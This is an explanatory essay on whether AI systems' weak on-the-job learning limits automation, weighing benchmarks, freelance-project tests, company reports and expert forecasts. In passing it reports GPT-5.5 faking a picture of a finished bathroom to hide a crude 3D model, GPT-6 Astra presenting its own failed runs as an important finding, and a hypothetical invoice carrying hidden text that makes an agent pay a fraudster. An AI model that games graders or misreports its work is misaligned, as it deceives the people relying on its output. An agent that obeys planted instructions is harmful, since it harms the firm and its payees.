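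The definition of novelty also covers cases where people would need instructions too. A new human assistant, for example, can't know whether her manager would rather save money or finish early without asking. Needing instructions puts machines at a disadvantage only if they have to ask more often than people do, or forget the answer sooner.

Even if people always had to do a tenth of the work on each project, each person could handle ten times as many projects. Companies would need far fewer employees unless demand for their products grew enormously. According to Liang, this would be a huge gain in productivity, but people would always be part of the process.

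Liang thinks the theory is most likely to fail on learning during a project, and wrote in March 2026 that no current system did this in the required way. Six months later, GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 cast doubt on that judgement, because the model learned the games without human help. It is less clear whether AI systems can learn office projects this way, because much of what they need to know is what their manager wants, and they may be able to find that out only by asking.

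## What does AI's record in paid work show?

In December 2025, Dwarkesh Patel wrote that AI models were becoming impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. Ajeya Cotra had noticed part of this gap early that year, when she said AI agents helped programmers far more than they helped her. Patel blames the gap largely on models' failure to learn on the job. But a system might do well in tests and then disappoint an employer for other reasons too, and results from paid work help to distinguish between these explanations.

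### Time horizons

The best-known measure of the length of tasks AI can complete comes from METR, the research organisation that compared maintainers with contractors. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has a model attempt the same ones. Models usually succeed at tasks that take people a short time and fail at those that take a long time. METR therefore fits a curve to the model's success rate and finds the task length at which it succeeds half the time, which it calls the 50% time horizon.

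METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave GPT-5, released in August 2025, a horizon of 214 minutes. By May 2026, METR's chart put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours", an increase of at least 4.5-fold. In between, METR had corrected its calculations, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. If the full correction applies to GPT-5, its horizon was 171 minutes and the increase was at least 5.6-fold. METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the chart doesn't show how much further the newest models have gone.

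A model with a 16-hour horizon fails half the tasks that take a person 16 hours, and most of the tasks are in software, where AI agents were already most useful when Cotra made her remark. So a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model can replace someone for two working days.

### Real freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on work that professionals have already done. The researchers recruited 358 experienced freelancers from the platform Upwork and bought samples of their past work. After adding some projects from elsewhere and removing unsuitable ones, they had 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation, audio editing and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, while the means were 28.9 hours and $633.

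An AI agent receives the brief and the files it needs, and produces the finished work. Three people then compare the agent's work with the professional's version and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's as at least equally good. The majority decides, and the automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Pairs of judges agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that they are reliable, because almost every project failed at launch. Judges who each accepted 3% of projects at random would also have agreed 94% of the time.

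When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, completed six projects, or 2.5%. Those six were worth $1,720, out of nearly $144,000 for all the projects. GPT-5 completed four. About 46% of all the AI deliverables were of poor quality, 36% were incomplete and 18% included corrupted files, and some had more than one of these faults. One agent submitted an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes. The successes were mostly in audio, image generation, report writing and code for interactive charts.

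Scores have since risen quickly. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, an update by the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit that created the index with Scale AI, is the source of the next four results in the table. The last three are less certain. Hinchcliffe (2026), an industry analyst, attributes them in a blog post, *The Looming Labor Cliff*, to comparisons Anthropic made when it launched Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, and Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result.

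| Agent or model | Automation rate | Equivalent number of projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Manus (at launch) | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

Some of the rise came from better test conditions. For its update, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent a desktop computer with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project and a graphics processor when it needed one. It also added a second agent that reviewed the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision, which the Center found improved results because agents tend to overrate their own work. The Center didn't publish scores for the older models under the same conditions, so we can't tell how much of the rise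 came from better models.

Even when AI can complete a project, it may not do so cheaply. Claude Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each project. If it had always spent the full amount, each accepted project would have cost about $950 (150 / 0.158), more than the average freelancer charged. The true figure is lower, since the Center set the limit so that most projects would finish below it. At a 41.3% success rate, the same spending would be $363 per accepted project. A client would also have to pay someone to check which projects were acceptable.

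### Why the two measures disagree

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 has a time horizon of about 12 hours. That is slightly longer than the median freelance project took. If the horizon applied to this kind of work, the model should therefore have completed roughly half the projects, but it completed 4.2%.

The Center for AI Safety looked for a time horizon in its results and found none. Models did no worse on projects that took people longer, and perhaps slightly better. No model could do some jobs that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music or playtesting a video game, yet models finished in minutes some digital art and programming work that would take a person hours. A time horizon therefore describes software tasks much better than it describes remote work as a whole.

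GDPval, OpenAI's test of tasks from many professions, produced a very different result in the same year as the index. Human raters judged the best model's work to be at least as good as a professional's in about 47% of cases. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* attributes the difference partly to GDPval's detailed instructions and describes the freelance briefs as underspecified. But Mazeika and colleagues checked that each brief and its files contained enough information to finish the project. The kind of work probably matters more, since GDPval's tasks mostly involve producing things like documents and spreadsheets, whereas the freelance projects include many videos, drawings and 3D models.

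The measured pass rate also depends on who judges the work. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and tuned it to match human decisions on older models' work. It passed 17.9% of projects by GPT-5.5, a newer model, while human judges passed only 6.3%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had produced a crude 3D model and used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of the finished bathroom. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice the mismatch, and AI judges are not good at using the software.

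This may explain part of the gap that Patel described. Developers often train and test their models with automatic graders, which reward work that looks good to a machine. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, solves extremely hard problems and is very good at producing work that an AI grader would score highly, but struggles to work out what the user wanted. He reports that most feedback from users was negative, though he relies on a collection of comments, not a survey.

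### An attempt to automate Epoch

Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that an employee's work would have to meet (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Epoch would still have rejected or revised every piece of work.

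Models did best on clearly defined work such as programming and data analysis, and worse when they had to use judgement or pick up a pattern from examples. Claude Fable 5.1 saw many examples of Epoch's graphics but still put far too much into its own chart. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but allowed them so little text that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models.

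The results slightly understate how useful AI was, because Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task that Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do acceptably at the first attempt, and which Epoch now partly automates. In a later test that included newer models, still none of the six models met Epoch's standard for employees, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's general index of AI capabilities (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

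The tests so far also leave out much of what employees do. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that involve talking to the client, working in a team or waiting to see results. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) argues that even high scores on the index, GDPval and a similar test called APEX-Agents would not mean that AI could do whole jobs, because the tests' tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained.

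### What companies report

Companies are using more AI, but so far the share reporting a financial benefit hasn't grown. According to McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of firms reporting any effect on earnings stayed at 37%. The benefits may still have grown, because a firm that saved $1 million last year and $20 million this year would count once in each survey. Managers also may not know how much of a change in earnings came from AI.

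Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang studied programmers and found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but releases of new software by only 30%, according to an MIT Sloan article from September 2026. Downloads didn't rise to match.

The gap between 180% and 30% could arise even if the AI's code had no faults. Suppose programmers spend 36% of the time needed for a release on writing code, and the rest on planning, testing and approval. If AI makes the coding 2.8 times as fast and nothing else changes, a release takes 0.64 + 0.36 / 2.8 = 0.77 of the time it used to, so the number of releases rises by 30%. Activity is an imperfect measure of speed, though, and AI may write more code than a release needs. The downloads suggest a further limit, which is that people may not want much more software than they already have.

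OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, finds that freelance demand is shifting between kinds of work, and that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. A client might use AI for a logo and hire someone to build an AI system for the business, so a higher automation rate doesn't necessarily mean less work for freelancers.

### Five explanations for the gap

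The following explanations could all be partly true, and all would fit a flat share of firms reporting higher earnings. But each also leads to a prediction that the others don't.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Slow learning | An employee pulls further ahead of the system the longer both do the same job |
| Unreliability | The same system sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails at the same task |
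| Missing information | The system does much better once it has the records and messages that a colleague has |
| Security | Employers refuse to use systems that already do the work well |
| Slow reorganisation | Firms with the same system get very different benefits, depending on how they arrange the work |

The early results of the Remote Labor Index rule out some of these for freelance work. The agents had all the information they needed, no confidential records to protect and no company to reorganise, and they still failed at more than 97% of the projects. Many of the failures don't look like the result of slow learning or unreliability either. An agent that draws a house out of childlike shapes can't draw well enough, or can't see that the drawing is bad. Mazeika and colleagues found that many agents couldn't check their own work when this meant looking, listening or trying out a game.

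#### Slow learning

If the November figures are right, the best automation rate rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about thirteen months. Developers achieved this by improving the models and the software around them and by giving the models more time to work, without building anything that learns over months as an employee does. So a lack of continual learning can't have been the main obstacle in most of the projects that AI now completes.

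Faster learning within a session might still have helped, because scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose over the same period. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick describes asking Claude Fable 5.2 to turn a small keyboard with light-up keys into a games console, a task for which he knew of no public instructions. The model read the code of two programs that control the keyboard, worked out how to use the keys and knob, and wrote six games that worked the first time.

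But the speed at which the best models learn new games doesn't seem to explain why some do better than others at paid work. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 did almost equally well on ARC-AGI-3 with their developers' own memory features, yet Claude Fable 5.2 completed about twice as many projects on the Remote Labor Index. AI also succeeded about as often on projects that took people a long time as on shorter ones. This is weak evidence against slow learning being a bottleneck. Longer projects should give people more chance to learn and pull ahead, but some of these projects took a long time only because they involved a lot of drawing or editing by hand.

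Epoch's results fit slow learning better. A new designer would be expected to pick up the organisation's style from a folder of its charts, but Claude Fable 5.1 didn't. In Continual Learning Bench, AI systems also sometimes did worse with experience than without it.

Slow learning is hardest to test as an explanation in jobs where people improve with practice, which is where it matters most. Freelance projects, METR's tasks and Epoch's tasks each end with a single piece of work, so they can't show whether an employee would have been much better by the fiftieth piece. A company could test this by giving an agent and a newly hired clerk the same invoices for three months, with the same corrections from the same manager, and comparing their error rates each week. If slow learning is the main obstacle, the clerk should improve much faster, even if the agent does better in the first week.

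#### Unreliability

The evidence for unreliability is more direct. In a test of questions about real spreadsheets and reports, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts, according to OpenAI figures in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). If every question were equally hard, the model would have been right about 91% of the time (0.91⁵ ≈ 0.62). Real questions vary in difficulty, so it was probably always right on many and usually wrong on others. Either way, an analyst who didn't know which answers to trust would have to check all of them.

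Epoch's own practice also fits this explanation. It began to automate chart-making only once a model could produce an acceptable chart most of the time. The improvement in freelance work after a critic reviewed it fits too, since an agent that does better after a second look already had the ability to do so.

Unreliability and slow learning are partly connected. A person who makes a serious mistake usually remembers it, so people become more reliable partly through experience. But developers can also make an AI system more reliable before they sell it, by training it on more examples or having it check its answers, and the employer benefits even if the system never learns on the job.

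#### Missing information

An accounts clerk can look up last year's dispute with a supplier or ask the person who handled it, but an AI agent may have only the invoice. If missing information is the main problem, connecting the agent to the company's records should improve its work immediately, with no change to the model. If slow learning is the main problem, the improvement should be smaller, because the agent would have the records but not the clerk's sense of which ones matter.

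None of the studies above tests this by running the same agent with and without a company's records. But they do show that information alone isn't enough, since the freelance briefs were complete and Epoch's tasks let models gather context and use tools. In the MIT FutureTech survey by Mertens and colleagues, however, models did acceptable work on most short office tasks when the prompt included everything they needed. These results suggest that missing information is a bigger obstacle for written office work, where the models already have the skills, than for design or video.

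Some of the information isn't written down anywhere. Its absence could explain the complaint that GPT-6.2 Astra misreads what users want, but poor judgement could explain it just as well. If a human assistant would have understood the same request, the model lacked judgement rather than information.

#### Security

A company may hold off on deploying an AI system that works well because someone could use it to harm the company. For example, a fraudster could hide text in an invoice instructing an AI agent to pay a different account. A clerk would ignore the text, but the agent might follow it. Giving the agent more access to records and payments makes it more useful but also increases the damage it could do.

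The freelance results indicate that security isn't the main obstacle, since agents failed at most projects even when they worked on a separate computer with nothing at risk. Security could matter more as scores improve, because an employer only has to decide whether to trust an agent with payments once it can process invoices. The McKinsey figures show that many large firms are willing to expand their use of agents, but they don't show what firms allow those agents to do. For example, a firm could run thousands of agents that answer staff questions and still forbid all of them to send money.

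#### Slow reorganisation

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that generative AI reached about 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. Changing how a company works takes longer than trying AI, because each job depends on others.

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of why better AI can make little difference for a while and then a large one. It treats work as a sequence of steps. When AI does a single step, a worker has to check the result, but when AI does several steps in a row, she has to check only the last result. The company saves the most by handing over a whole chain, but a long chain works only if AI rarely fails at any step.

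Suppose a task has three steps that each take a worker 30 minutes by hand. Checking AI's result takes her 20 minutes, whether it did one step or all three, and if the result is wrong, the AI starts again. If AI does all three steps, with a success rate of p per step, she will spend an average of 20 / p³ minutes checking.

| AI's success rate per step | Worker's time if AI does all three steps | Worker's time under the best arrangement |
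|---|---|---|
| 40% | 313 minutes | 90 minutes (all by hand) |
| 55% | 120 minutes | 90 minutes (all by hand) |
| 70% | 58 minutes | 58 minutes |
| 90% | 27 minutes | 27 minutes |

An improvement from 40% to 55% would look impressive in a test but save the company nothing. Going from 55% to 70% would save a third of the worker's time, but only if the company rearranged the work so that AI did all three steps together. The flat share of firms reporting higher earnings could therefore be due to unreliability, slow reorganisation or both, and that share wouldn't be a good guide to the next few years.

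Demirer and colleagues also found signs of this in how AI is currently used. AI tends to do blocks of neighbouring steps, and companies use it for a smaller share of the work when the steps that suit it are scattered among steps that don't. For many occupations, the researchers had to ask a language model what order the tasks come in, but they found the same patterns in business processes documented by practitioners.

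Slow learning wouldn't explain why the order of steps matters so much. It also wouldn't explain the result of an experiment by Kim and colleagues, which Demirer and colleagues cite. Kim and colleagues gave start-ups the same AI tools and training, but varied what the founders learned about reorganising production around the tools. The results fit what economists found with earlier information technology, where productivity rose mainly in firms that also changed how they worked.

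## Could AI that is good mainly at AI research remove the limit?

AI companies should find it easier than most employers to reorganise their work around AI, because they build the systems and can retrain them when they fail. They also research better ways for machines to learn. A system that was good at AI research but slow to learn anything else might therefore help its developers build one that learns new tasks quickly. Slow learning would then delay automation only until they succeeded.

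Ajeya Cotra and colleagues discussed this argument in their 2023 dialogue. AI research suits direct training better than most work does, because nearly all of it happens on computers and a program can often check the result within hours. Developers can therefore train a system for it without solving human-like learning first, as in Cotra's grizzly-bear argument. The system then speeds up the search for better learning methods. Cotra expected human-like learning to arrive "deep into the Singularity", a period of extremely fast progress driven by AI. But she thought a system that could learn as broadly as people would come only a few years after the first transformative ones.

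This reasoning changed her forecasts. She used to think developers might have to train systems on very long tasks, mainly to make them efficient at learning new things. That seemed less necessary once she focused on how soon AI could speed up AI research.

### How much faster would research go?

Daniel Kokotajlo, who was working on model capabilities at OpenAI, guessed that research there could go about ten times as fast with AI engineers that thought ten times as fast as people. Oliver Habryka, who moderated the dialogue, objected that most recent progress seemed to come from using more computing power, which AI engineers would not supply. Kokotajlo replied that he meant only progress in algorithms, which seemed to him to account for about half of the total. On that split, a tenfold speedup in algorithmic progress would make overall progress 0.5 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.5 times as fast. The figure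 could be lower, because testing new algorithms also takes computing power.

Cotra thought a system which seemed to do an engineer's job would not bring a tenfold increase straight away, because companies would first have to fit it into their work, improve it and rearrange the work around it. The many small failures she expected from weak generalisation would make this harder. Kokotajlo expected AI to do much of this tedious fixing itself by then, and Cotra accepted that. They agreed that their disagreement was about quantities. Cotra expected to need larger models or more practical work than Kokotajlo did.

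In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra pointed out that better software is only one of the ways AI could speed up its own development. AI systems also need chips, and chip factories need machines that are themselves made by other machines. A company could automate its programming and still have to wait years for a new chip factory.

### Erdil's doubt

Ege Erdil expected AI to help engineers at AI companies more than it helped most people, but not to do everything those engineers do. He thought it might lose track during long reasoning, fail to fix complex code that ran badly, or have poor intuitions about which research directions were promising.

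His second worry looks weaker now. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a routine upgrade that began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and very little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the obscure one that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic says this work would normally take two to three days. Intuitions about research directions are harder to test, and most of the remaining disagreement is about them.

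Erdil closely linked research ability to general ability in his answers to a scenario by Kokotajlo. Late in the scenario, an AI system at a leading company is "basically doing all the work by itself". At that stage, Erdil raised his probability of artificial general intelligence by 2027 from 30% to 95%, because he could hardly imagine AI doing nearly all the work of an AI company without being generally intelligent. This surprised Cotra, who had read the scenario as AI doing the research while people managed it, and who didn't think that a system able to do research could necessarily do everything else.

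Erdil replied that if the system did only research, his figure would be lower and he might hardly change his forecast. But he didn't expect anyone to build a system that could automate AI research but not the company's other work. If he is right, developers can't use AI research to get around slow learning, because fully automating research would itself depend on the missing ability.

### Does choosing what to research require human-like learning?

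Suppose a company wants its models to learn from a year of work without forgetting old skills. Once a researcher has proposed a method, an AI system can write the code, train a small model and measure the result. The company then has to decide whether a method that did slightly worse than the old one in a small model deserves a trial in a model a thousand times larger. It may have only a handful of comparable cases to go on, and the trial could take months. If making such decisions well requires learning from a few unfamiliar examples, AI would already need something like the human learning ability that the research is meant to produce.

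Developers might get around this by training a system on records of past experiments so it can predict which ideas will work. This should help with ideas that resemble earlier ones, but less with a really new learning method, which is the kind of idea the argument depends on.

AI systems could also make up for poor judgement by running more experiments. If one in five of a good researcher's ideas works, but only one in fifty of an AI system's does, the company has to run ten times as many experiments for each success. The company can afford that many experiments on small models, but not on its largest ones.

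The simplest solution is to let people keep deciding which research to pursue. Anthropic argues that even if Claude never develops good research judgement, each researcher can direct far more work when Claude does the rest. Major new ideas arrive years apart, and most progress in between comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. This is a good reply to the claim that AI must fully automate research before it can speed research up. But human-like learning might require one of the rare major ideas, and Anthropic acknowledges that good research judgement might itself require a new design that more computing power and data can't replace.

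### Experiments with AI researchers

AI does very well when people set the goal and a program can measure success. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by having it try to make some training code run faster without breaking it. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast.

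Anthropic also gave a group of Claude agents a more open question, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as if trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents proposed and ran their own experiments, shared their findings and reached 97% after a combined 800 hours of work and about $18,000 of computing power.

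But Anthropic's researchers had chosen the question and designed the scoring, so the agents could always measure their progress. The method the agents found also didn't work as well in models of the size that Anthropic sells. A search for better learning methods could easily have the same problem, because researchers would have to test most ideas in small models first.

An AI system that can run a whole project may still not produce useful research. In a later comment on the dialogue, Kokotajlo predicted a stage at which AI could write research papers by itself, but the papers would often contain bugs and mostly be unimportant. He predicted that AI companies would laugh at the idea of putting such a system in charge of their computers. He expected this stage to begin by about the end of 2025 and last roughly two years.

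Anthropic has tried to measure research judgement more directly. It collected 129 moments from early 2026 when one of its researchers, working with Claude on an open-ended problem, took a wrong turn. It showed various models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared each model's suggestion with what the researcher did. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion 51% of the time and Claude Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

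The improvement is more informative than the 64%, because Anthropic picked moments when people had chosen badly. A model could win more than half of those comparisons and still have worse judgement than people overall. The judge was also a version of Claude and may prefer suggestions like its own. The decisions were ones like where to look next for the cause of a crash, and a model can learn a lot about those from past sessions, but no company has thousands of past decisions about which new learning method to develop.

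### What the companies report

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People direct it and still set the research priorities. The companies themselves produced all the figures in this table.

| Company | Finding | Date (2026) | Who judged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Research staff produced about 4 times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI | March | 130 employees, in a poll (median answer) |
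| Anthropic | Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions on the most open-ended programming tasks | May | Claude |
| Anthropic | Claude led 26% of AI research and development | August | Anthropic's own models |
| OpenAI | Over half of the intern's successful tasks of four to eight hours needed human intervention | September | OpenAI |

The 26% figure comes from a scale developed by Epoch AI, according to Raj's *AI is now building AI* (2026). At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls leading, AI does most of the task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Claude's share of the work at level 4 was below 1% in February. By August, more than 90% of the work was at level 3 or higher, but none was at level 5, full autonomy.

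Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* (2026) explains that Anthropic based the ratings on internal records, including Slack messages. A level 5 system would have to identify a problem, decide what work it required, and develop, test and introduce a solution without human involvement. So level 5, unlike level 4, includes the disputed ability to choose what to work on. A rise from 26% to 60% would show that people were giving Claude larger tasks, but not that Claude could decide which tasks were worth doing.

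The share of work that AI leads is also a poor measure of research speed. Suppose AI leads 26% of the work, which normally takes 26% of researchers' time, and reduces that time to zero while the rest takes as long as before. Research would then go 1 / 0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. A larger increase would have to come partly from speeding up the work that people still direct closely.

### METR's review of Anthropic

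In November 2026, METR, which publishes the time horizons, released an outside estimate of the overall effect after spending eleven weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic had earlier found no sustained doubling of its pace, and it put the increase at 1.7 times in the technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not yet released.

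METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the increase. It attributed about 80% of the increase to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty. If the pace doubled, AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast. If algorithms and computing power each account for half of progress, as in Kokotajlo's split, algorithmic progress would have had to be about 2.6 times as fast. That is a large effect but far below his tenfold figure.

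Anthropic's employees gave much higher estimates of their own gains in informal Slack polls, with some putting the effect of the newest model as high as 12 times. METR considered these polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and one person's faster work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. Cotra gave another reason for caution in her 80,000 Hours interview. In an earlier METR experiment, programmers who were allowed to use AI finished their tasks more slowly than those who weren't.

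Outsiders can't properly check METR's conclusion because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful from the published report. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also said METR had found that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own. METR's interviewees similarly said that AI mostly assists people, although METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more.

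The review supports the first half of the research-first argument. AI systems without human-like learning have probably made AI research considerably faster, though people still make the most important choices. The review gives much less support to the second half, that faster research will produce human-like learning. METR relied on tests with easily checked answers and warned that these may exaggerate real improvement. A company could double its rate of improvement on such tests without progressing any faster towards a model that learns from a year in the same job.

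A single increase in speed also doesn't mean that progress will keep accelerating. Suppose each generation of models makes research 50% faster, but the next improvement of the same size takes 60% more work. That improvement then takes about 7% longer than the last one (1.6 / 1.5), and progress gradually slows. If it takes only 40% more work, it takes about 7% less time, and progress keeps accelerating without outside help. Cunningham and colleagues judged that such feedback loops were not yet self-sustaining. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next twelve months, but it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the review and wasn't confident in that conclusion.

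### Would it take a new paradigm?

Some sceptics think that human-like learning will take a completely different approach from language models. The blogger Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) that this wouldn't necessarily mean a long wait. He used Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted for a certain time will probably last about as long again. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, dates from 2017. Nine years had passed without an equally important advance, so his middle estimate for the next one was nine more years.

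The rule assumes that we are at a random point between two breakthroughs. If t years have passed since the last one, the chance that the next is still more than x years away is

chance = t / (t + x)

With t = 9, the next advance on the scale of the transformer has a 9 / 12, or 75%, chance of taking more than three years and a 25% chance of coming sooner. Another advance as large as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, has a 25% chance of coming within about five years. The formula also gives a 10% chance that the next transformer-scale advance takes more than 81 years, so it supports great uncertainty more than a short wait.

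Alexander thinks the wait will be shorter than the rule implies, because there are far more AI researchers than before and AI will increasingly contribute to the research. He also expects companies to use a new approach quickly. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but he attributes most of that time to building larger systems, and companies already have the computers.

Alexander's 25% estimate covers any advance as important as the transformer, whatever it does. If only one in three such advances made human-like learning possible, the chance of getting it from the next one within three years would be about 8%. Alexander also expects companies to avoid risky new approaches while larger language models keep improving, and to try alternatives within months if the improvement stops. But test scores could keep rising for years while models remained poor at learning on the job,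 and companies that relied on those scores would have little reason to look for something else.

Readers of Astral Codex Ten disagreed about whether today's models could be a starting point. Some cited the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, who doubts that developers can turn a model trained by imitation into one that really keeps learning. If he is right, a company might have to start again with a different kind of training, and decades of recorded experiments on language models would be a poor guide. Another reader thought the obstacle was mainly economic. Companies replace their models every few months, and a model that learned at work would require a separate copy for each customer. Each copy would have to start learning again after every upgrade. If so, even after a research breakthrough, customers would have to wait until separate copies were affordable and could pass on what they had learned.

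## How much should the evidence move a forecast?

Nobody knows how long it will take to build machines that learn like people, or whether broad automation requires them, so any forecast of when it will arrive depends on how the forecaster weighs incomplete evidence. In the 2023 dialogue, before most of the evidence existed, Cotra and two colleagues each gave a median forecast for when AI could replace people in 99% of the fully remote jobs of the time. A median is a date that the forecaster thinks is as likely to be too early as too late.

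| Debater | Median wait | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 4 years | 2027 |
| Ajeya Cotra | 13 years | 2036 |
| Ege Erdil | 40 years | 2063 |

There is a lot of uncertainty around the medians. Erdil thought there was a one-in-three chance that it would take more than 75 years, and a one-in-five chance that it would take more than 175. Cotra gave a 25% chance that progress would be at least as fast as Kokotajlo expected, and a 15% chance that it would be at least as slow as Erdil expected.

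Erdil thought there was an even chance that models which predict AI progress mainly from growth in computing power were basically right. If he had been sure of them, he would have roughly agreed with Cotra, but he expected a much longer wait if they were wrong, because he saw no other clear route to such an AI. Suppose the chance of automating these jobs within 40 years is 80% if the models are right and 20% if they are wrong. With equal weight on each case, the overall chance is 50%, which makes the median 40 years. If new evidence raises the probability that the models are right to 75%, the overall chance of automation within 40 years rises to 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 20% = 65%.

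The debaters also disagreed about how much to allow for unexpected delays. Kokotajlo would add about three years to a forecast, and thought the other two would multiply the whole waiting time. He argued that people underestimate delays when they imagine a series of steps, but that this is no reason to lengthen a forecast based on a measured trend. He had already doubled the waiting time in his fastest scenario, which moved the change from 2025 to 2027.

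### A scenario in six stages

Near the end of the dialogue, Kokotajlo sketched a fast scenario and asked how likely artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2027 would seem after each stage:

1. **Early 2024:** A model better than GPT-4 can read a screen and use a keyboard and mouse.
2. **Third quarter of 2024:** Its developer trains it to be a general assistant that works in the background.
3. **Early 2025:** A larger model plays board games and some video games decently at the first attempt.
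4. **Third quarter of 2025:** A newer model trains continually on data from its customers and becomes reliable at more and more tasks. Researchers at AI companies get about twice as much done.
5. **Early 2026:** The next model does nearly all the AI research at its company, while people watch and make suggestions.
6. **Third quarter of 2026:** Superintelligent AGI arrives.

| After stage | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
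|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| 1 | 50% | 28% | 6% |
| 2 | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| 3 | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| 4 | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| 5 | 95% | 87% | 95% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

To compare how strongly each person would react to a stage, we can convert the probabilities to odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Between stages 4 and 5, the odds change as follows:

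- **Erdil:** from 0.30 / 0.70 = 0.43 to 0.95 / 0.05 = 19, which is 44 times as high
- **Cotra:** from 0.75 / 0.25 = 3 to 0.87 / 0.13 = 6.7, which is 2.2 times as high
- **Kokotajlo:** from 0.90 / 0.10 = 9 to 0.95 / 0.05 = 19, which is 2.1 times as high

By Bayes' theorem, the factor of 44 means Erdil thought stage 5 was 44 times as likely to follow stage 4 if AGI comes by 2027 as if it doesn't.

The debaters would have reacted much more similarly to the earlier stages. From the start to stage 4, Kokotajlo's odds rise by a factor of 9, Cotra's by 12 and Erdil's by 7. Kokotajlo's odds are 16 times Erdil's at the start and 21 times at stage 4, so seeing better assistants and researchers who are twice as productive would not have brought their forecasts any closer.

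The figures also show that Erdil didn't expect stage 4 to lead quickly to stage 5. If q is the chance that stage 5 follows as described, his 30% probability of AGI at stage 4 must be at least 0.95 × q, so q is at most 32%. The same calculation gives a maximum of 86% for Cotra and 95% for Kokotajlo.

Part of the factor of 44 comes from Erdil reading stage 5 as AI running the whole laboratory. He would have changed his forecast far less if the AI had automated only the research. A change from 30% to 40%, for example, would have raised his odds by a factor of only 1.6. So he was mainly reacting to the idea of AI running an organisation, which is much closer to boardroom work than doing experiments.

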